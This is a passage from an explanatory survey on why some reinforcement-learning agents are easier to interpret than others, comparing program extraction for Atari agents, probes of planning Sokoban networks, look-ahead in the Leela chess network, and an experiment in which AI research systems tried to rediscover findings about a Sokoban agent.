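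That description is doubtful because damping normally opposes speed, and the program contains only positions. Unequal coefficients would make the paddle settle at a slightly different height from the ball. If the paddle's coefficient were 5% larger, the paddle would settle at about 95 for a ball at height 100.

The program scored an average of 11.1 over 100 games, compared with 18.9 for the DQN. Penkov and Ramamoorthy attribute the gap to information that their detector leaves out. The search method may also have contributed. It was biased toward short programs and could use only addition, subtraction and scaling, so it was very unlikely to find a policy that relied on timing or aimed its shots.

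A larger problem is that Penkov and Ramamoorthy only watched the agent. Any good Pong player has to bring its paddle to the ball, even one that repeats a fixed loop of moves, like the pruned machine of Danesh and colleagues. In a single recording, such a player might also look like a controller following the ball.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) extracted longer programs from trained networks for eight Atari games. Each program is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A test can use one coordinate or the difference between two, such as the height of the paddle minus the height of the ball. Without these differences, no tree came close to matching its network.

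The objects in Seaquest have 172 features, so comparing every pair gives 14,706 possible differences. Kohler and colleagues dropped the features that never change, which left 54 features and 1,431 differences. Without this step, the method ran out of memory on the games with the most features.

To fit a tree, they let the current tree play and recorded the action the network would have taken at each step. They added these examples to the data, fitted a new tree, and repeated this until they had ten trees, then kept the one that played best. This helped keep small errors from building up, because each new tree was trained on situations that earlier trees had reached through their mistakes. The games also used sticky actions, which repeat the previous action at random, so a tree couldn't succeed by memorising one sequence.

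With 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat their networks on six of the eight games. Tennis was too hard for a single tree of this size, but Kohler and colleagues did better by fitting one tree for each side of the net. The method also depends on having the right variables. A list of moving objects leaves out the walls a player needs to find its way in Ms. Pac-Man, and a Seaquest program can't manage its oxygen if the list doesn't include the oxygen level.

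These programs are easy to change. The original Seaquest tree rescued at least one diver in 18.6% of cases, because the game gives no reward for picking divers up. Kohler and colleagues added one line that makes the submarine go up when it has a diver, and the figure rose to 98.5%.

### What a program shows about the network

The Pong tree is the best example of how a program can differ from the network it imitates. One of its six tests uses the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The two heights are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so either one works. When Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, the tree played as well as before, and it kept playing well in a modified game where the opponent stands still after hitting the ball.

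A tree that uses the opponent's position doesn't show that the network uses it too. When two variables are almost identical, a tree can reproduce the network's actions with either, whichever one the network uses. To find out which the network uses, researchers have to separate the variables and observe how it plays. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier work that did this and found that many trained policies play worse when the opponent stands still, which supports the suspicion that networks in general rely on the opponent's position.

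Nineteen machine learning practitioners rated the Pong tree more interpretable than programs from three other methods. These ratings measure how readable the program is, and even a very readable program can misrepresent the network. Kohler and colleagues also judge the Atari trees mainly by score, rather than by how often the trees choose the same action as the network.

The trees do show, though, that good play in several of the games needs only a few dozen tests on object positions, even with randomness. If the networks for those games are hard to explain, it isn't because the games require a complicated strategy.

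### How much pixels can account for

Pixel input is probably not the main reason these agents are hard to explain. If it were, the early layers, which find objects on the screen, should be the hardest to understand. But researchers have explained that step best in both the CoinRun agent and the maze agent, and the largest gap is in how the network then chooses a move. Pixels do make a complete explanation longer, because a network that plays from the screen has to find the ball before it can react to it, while a program that is given object positions skips that step.

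Kundu's agents read console memory instead of pixels and have about one hundredth as many weights as the Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues, but no one has yet explained how they play an episode. This is only weak evidence, since Claude's task was to name the game, not to explain how the agents play.

The layout of the input may matter more than whether it consists of pixels. The Sokoban networks keep their plans on a grid shaped like the board, but console memory has no such layout. In Breakout, bytes 99 and 101 hold the ball's coordinates, but their place in memory is unrelated to where the ball is, and the neurons that receive them don't correspond to locations on the screen.

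Pixels therefore seem to account for some of the extra work, but for little of the gap between recognising objects and explaining actions. Researchers could test this directly by training the same Sokoban network on boards drawn with detailed figures several pixels wide and looking for the same path channels. If the channels appeared as clearly as before, pixels would explain very little of the difference. Researchers could also run the opposite test by training a Sokoban-style network on MinAtar's small grids, where every object has its own square, to see whether they can explain how it plays an Atari-like game.

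## Planning agents, reactive agents and how they were studied

A network trained on an Atari-like game might never form a plan, even with a simple input and a grid-shaped memory, and this could be the main difference from puzzle-solving agents. If a network has planned where a box will go over the next 20 moves, its activations represent those moves before the agent makes them. Researchers can read the plan with a probe and edit it to change how the agent plays. A reactive agent has no such plan. When it jumps over a saw, its network may represent nothing about what happens after the landing, because its next action depends on a frame the game hasn't produced yet. If this is right, researchers haven't found representations of whole episodes inside Atari and Procgen agents because those agents don't form them.

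Planning must be part of why puzzle-solving agents have been easier to explain, since a probe can't find a plan in an agent that doesn't make one. But it isn't the whole explanation, because planning agents aren't reliably even fairly easy to explain, and reactive agents aren't reliably hard.

### Predicting four kinds of Sokoban agent

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) came close to a controlled test in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* because they used the same game throughout. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban for 25 million steps each. Two, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. The third, a DRC agent, had the same architecture as the Sokoban agents that researchers have partly explained. The fourth, IMPALA, which they classed as non-planning, was a convolutional network without memory.

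A separate network then predicted each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted only if all five were right. For MuZero, about 40% of predictions were right when the network received just the board and the current action, and 87% when it also received MuZero's plan. If errors were independent, accuracy per action would rise from about 83% to 97%. MuZero searches again at every step and can abandon its plan, which may account for some of the remaining errors.

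The DRC agent's activations improved the predictions only moderately, and so did the IMPALA agent's. This result fits poorly with the idea that planning makes a network easy to interpret. But the test was not well suited to DRC. Bush and colleagues later found that DRC's plan records where boxes will go but not when, while this test required five actions in the right order. The agent had also trained for only a tenth as long as theirs. The IMPALA agent was labelled "non-planning" based on how such agents usually behave, not on an examination of this network.

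Chung and colleagues also tried simulation. They trained a model of the game, let each agent play five steps inside it, and gave the result to the predictor. This predicted the actions of both DRC and IMPALA very well, better than the explicit planners' plans predicted theirs. A reactive agent's network may not represent its future actions, but a researcher with a good copy of the game can still find out what the agent will do. Researchers have exact copies of the Atari and Procgen games, but simulation doesn't explain why the agent acts as it does.

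Explicit plans were more useful when chance or hidden information made the game hard to model. One variant ignored a quarter of the agent's actions at random, and another drew the character up to one square away from its true position. In such variants, predictions based on simulation generally lost more accuracy than predictions based on explicit plans, though Chung and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind per variant.

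### Explaining an agent without a plan

A reactive agent can be explained completely, even though it does not plan. In CartPole, the short rule that Danesh and colleagues extracted and the physics of the pole together determine the whole episode.

To explain an agent that has no plan to read, researchers need a rule that covers every situation the agent will meet. For a CoinRun agent, the rule has to cover saws, enemies, pits and the agent's own speed, and nobody has yet extracted such a rule from a network.

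### Look-ahead in a chess network

A network can also look ahead even when researchers can't explain its games. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search, so it chose each move in a single forward pass. The network has 109 million weights, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues.

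The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They altered each board slightly, for instance by adding a piece, in a way that changed Leela's answer but barely affected the weaker version. They then copied Leela's activations on the altered board into its run on the original, one square at a time.

The square where the player's second move would land mattered far more than most others. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 ordinary squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried information from the second move's landing square to the first move's. A probe could identify the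 second move with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence for a local mechanism, but it covers only a few moves in puzzles that the researchers chose because look-ahead seemed likely. They write that they can't describe the algorithm precisely, and they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. To explain a whole game, we would also need to know what the network does in the many quiet positions that the puzzles leave out.

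Even in puzzles, look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. In some puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move, but Leela's final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 that Leela solved, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues.

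The forgotten puzzles showed all the earlier signs of look-ahead. The later moves of the solution were readable, and disturbing them still affected the output. But the last layers shifted Leela towards safer play. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3%. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations against this shift, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

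Predicting Leela's move from its look-ahead would have given the wrong answer on every forgotten puzzle. Understanding a network's planning mechanism is therefore not enough to predict even its next action, because other parts of the network can override that mechanism. The Sokoban network's moves are easier to predict from its plan, because the channels that select the next move take it almost directly from the plan.

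### The Sokoban architecture in other games

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained the DRC architecture on three grid games besides Sokoban and on five Atari games that they thought involved some planning: Alien, Asteroids, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down. It reached state-of-the-art scores in three of the Atari games and competitive scores in the other two. The Atari version has the same three layers of map-shaped memory as their Sokoban version, but 2.9 million weights instead of 2.0 million.

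These results concern only behaviour. An agent can score well in Atari without planning, and in three of the five games, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, DRC did about as well as a network with an ordinary LSTM. Guez and colleagues used a better test for planning, giving the agent extra thinking steps before it moved, but they ran it only on Sokoban. The test is harder to run on Atari because the game continues while the agent does nothing. A researcher could freeze the game and show the network the same frame several times, but the network might behave oddly because this rarely happened in training.

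Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC agent in one other game, Mini PacMan, where the player eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts give chase. The agent received symbols instead of pixels. The kind of probe that had worked for the agent's future steps in Sokoban found little here, but probes did better when they covered only the next 16 steps. Using the activations at a single square, the probes predicted fairly well whether the agent would visit that square, but they needed activations from neighbouring squares to predict the direction well. The predicted paths often led to a power pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed during play. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary and report no interventions, so the paths may not affect what the agent does.

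This comparison is especially useful because the architecture, symbolic input and type of probe were the same as in Sokoban. The plan was still harder to read, probably because of the game. Nothing in Sokoban moves unless the agent moves it, so a good plan remains good until the agent has carried it out. In Mini PacMan, ghosts can spoil a plan within a few steps, and the maze refills with food whenever the agent clears it. An agent's planning may help researchers mainly when the plan stays valid for most of the episode. Even an Atari agent that plans might have no reason to form such a plan.

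Bush and colleagues also proposed a way to look for plans in Breakout, but did not run the experiment. They would probe for the bricks that the agent will remove over its next ten hits, check whether these form a tunnel that develops step by step, and then edit the activations to move the tunnel. This would be a much better test of whether agents aim at tunnels than the saliency maps were.

Their methods work on quite different networks within Sokoban. They trained a ResNet, a deep network without memory, and edited its activations to make it take a longer route through whole levels. These were the same handmade levels as before, so the results show control over entire episodes, but only simple ones. Probes for box pushes improved until about the 10th of the network's 24 blocks, and probes for the agent's own steps until about the 16th. This suggests that the network computes the boxes' routes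 before the agent's. The edits worked very well in the first block, even though the probes were more accurate in later blocks.

### When positions in the network match places in the game

Every network in which Bush and colleagues found a plan has maps in which each position corresponds to one square of the board. They built the ResNet's blocks without pooling, which shrinks a map by merging neighbouring positions, so its maps stayed the same size as the board. A 3×3 filter then moves information by one square, the same distance a Sokoban push moves a box. Taufeeque and colleagues could therefore look at a filter and recognise a push to the right.

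In Leela, each of the 64 squares also has its own activations, which Jenner and colleagues describe as the key to their analysis. Chess pieces can cross the board in one move, but attention can connect any two squares. The researchers found that 22 of the network's 360 attention heads mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 a bishop's move apart and 29 a rook's move apart. Local moves therefore make the analysis easier, but it may matter more that each location has its own activations.

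This match can also help the agent. When Guez and colleagues replaced DRC's map-shaped memory with a flat list of numbers, the share of Sokoban test levels it solved after a billion steps fell from 99% to 74%. So a network without the map might have a plan that is worse as well as harder to read, or no plan at all.

A network's positions can still match the board's squares when the pictures are more detailed. The original DRC agent saw Sokoban as 80×80-pixel images, with each square drawn at 8×8 pixels, and its first layers reduced the image to a 10×10 map with one position per square. Guez and colleagues have already trained the kind of agent needed to test whether detailed pictures make path channels harder to find.

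In the Atari version, the first layers reduce a 210×160 screen to a 14×10 map, so each position covers about 15×16 pixels. A small ball can move for some time within one position, and one step of the game doesn't correspond to one step on the map.

The maze agent's network shrinks its maps too. In the largest mazes, each position on its 16×16 map covers about 2.4 squares. Another halving, to 8×8, would raise that to nearly 10. A corridor and the walls on both sides of it would then share a position, and a single arrow there could not show which corridor the agent will take. The network could still spread that information over several channels, but researchers could no longer see it as a path on a map. In the actual network, researchers still found the cheese channels, so a rough match between map and maze is enough for locating an object, though tracing a route probably requires a closer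 one.

A scrolling view causes a different problem. In Sokoban, an arrow can stay at the same position until the agent reaches it. In CoinRun the view follows the agent, so the same platform appears at a different position in each frame. To keep a plan lined up with the level, a network with memory would have to shift it:

$$h_{t+1}(x) \approx h_t(x + d_t)$$

Here $h_t(x)$ is the plan's activation at horizontal position $x$, and $d_t$ is how far the view has moved to the right, in map positions. In Sokoban $d_t$ is always zero. Filters can shift a map, but the correct shift depends on the agent's speed and may be a fraction of a position. The 2020 CoinRun agent has no memory, so it avoids this problem but can't carry a plan from one frame to the next.

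A poor match also makes it harder to show that there is no plan. Bush and colleagues suggest probing all the activations in a layer at once if the plan isn't stored square by square. Such a probe has many more weights, so it is more likely to compute the answer itself. If it fails, the plan may still be there in a form the probe can't read.

### Method, effort and choice of game

Researchers also studied these agents with different methods. Most of the saliency studies of Atari agents appeared between 2018 and 2021, while the Sokoban studies of 2024 and 2025 used probes, interventions and, eventually, the weights themselves. Timing doesn't fully explain the difference, since the CoinRun team was already editing weights in 2020. But a saliency map would probably have missed the Sokoban agent's plan, so the fact that saliency studies found no such plan in Atari agents is hardly evidence that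 those agents don't plan.

The Sokoban researchers also built on each other's work unusually often. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the probes that Bush and colleagues had designed, and in 2025 they analyzed the same trained network in more detail. Adrià Garriga-Alonso was an author of all three papers. Similarly, the chess paper *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies the network that Jenner and colleagues used. Atari researchers more often started with a new agent.

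Taufeeque and colleagues write that they chose Sokoban because researchers already agreed that DRC plans there. That is a sensible way to pick a case, but it makes the comparison with Atari unfair. If researchers work hardest on agents they expect to plan, those agents will end up with the best explanations even if planning makes them no easier to explain.

A recent experiment gives some idea of how much the investigator matters. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave several AI research systems a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether such agents form plans and how the plans guide behaviour. The systems had no internet access. Du and Chung had divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts, and they counted how many each system rediscovered.

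Du and Chung's own system, Station, in which several AI models choose and pursue research directions independently, recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2 recovered 6.1%, which is less than one finding per attempt, and three versions of AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. All the systems had about the same amount of time to run experiments. Du and Chung say the weaker systems chose unsuitable things to probe for early on, which held back their later work. Even Station did not discover that the agent plans forward from boxes and backward from targets.

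The score has some problems. It measures agreement with one paper, so a system that found a different but correct account would get no credit. The AI models may also have learned about the original results during training, though that would make their low scores more surprising. Chung is an author of both papers, but an expert who did not know which system had written each report mostly agreed with the automatic scoring.

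The amount that investigators found therefore varied by a factor of about 12, even with the same game and type of agent. Someone who saw only the weakest reports might conclude that the Sokoban agent was as hard to explain as an Atari agent. Atari agents may not contain equally neat plans, but a few failed attempts to find one would be weak evidence that they don't.

### Why these comparisons cannot isolate a cause

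The table sets out what researchers have found in each agent and the conditions that might have helped them.

| Agent | Evidence of planning | Do positions match places? | Main methods | What the results cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC, Sokoban | Strong | Yes | Probes, edits, weights | Much of an episode |
| ResNet, Sokoban | Preliminary | Yes | Probes, edits | Routes through simple levels |
| DRC, Mini PacMan | Weak | Yes | Probes | Likely path over 16 steps |
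| Leela, chess | Strong in selected puzzles | Yes | Probes, edits | A local mechanism |
| Maze agent | Unknown | Roughly | Edits | Goals and destinations |
| CoinRun agent, 2020 | None reported | Only relative to the agent | Attribution, weight edits | Objects and hazards |
| DRC, Atari | Untested | Coarsely | Scores | Behaviour |
| Other Atari agents | Mostly untested | Varies | Mostly saliency maps | Influential regions, some whole-game machines |

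The first and last rows differ in every column, as well as in the game and the amount of research done. Any one of these differences, or several together, could explain the gap. Adding more Atari agents studied only with saliency maps would not help separate them, because the same conditions would still change together.

The conditions also affect one another. A memory laid out like a map seems to help a network solve Sokoban, and it also makes any plan easier to read. Signs of planning then attracted researchers who were looking for plans and had suitable tools. So planning could contribute to a good explanation both by giving researchers something to read and by making them more likely to look.

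Even the closest comparisons change more than one thing. Chung and colleagues kept the game the same, but their agents differed in architecture, training algorithm and the activations available to the predictor. The Mini PacMan study used the same architecture as the Sokoban study, but it consisted of a few preliminary probes in an appendix, so the weaker result could be due to the game or to the smaller effort. To find out which, researchers could apply the full set of Sokoban methods to the DRC agents that play Atari and spend as much time on them.
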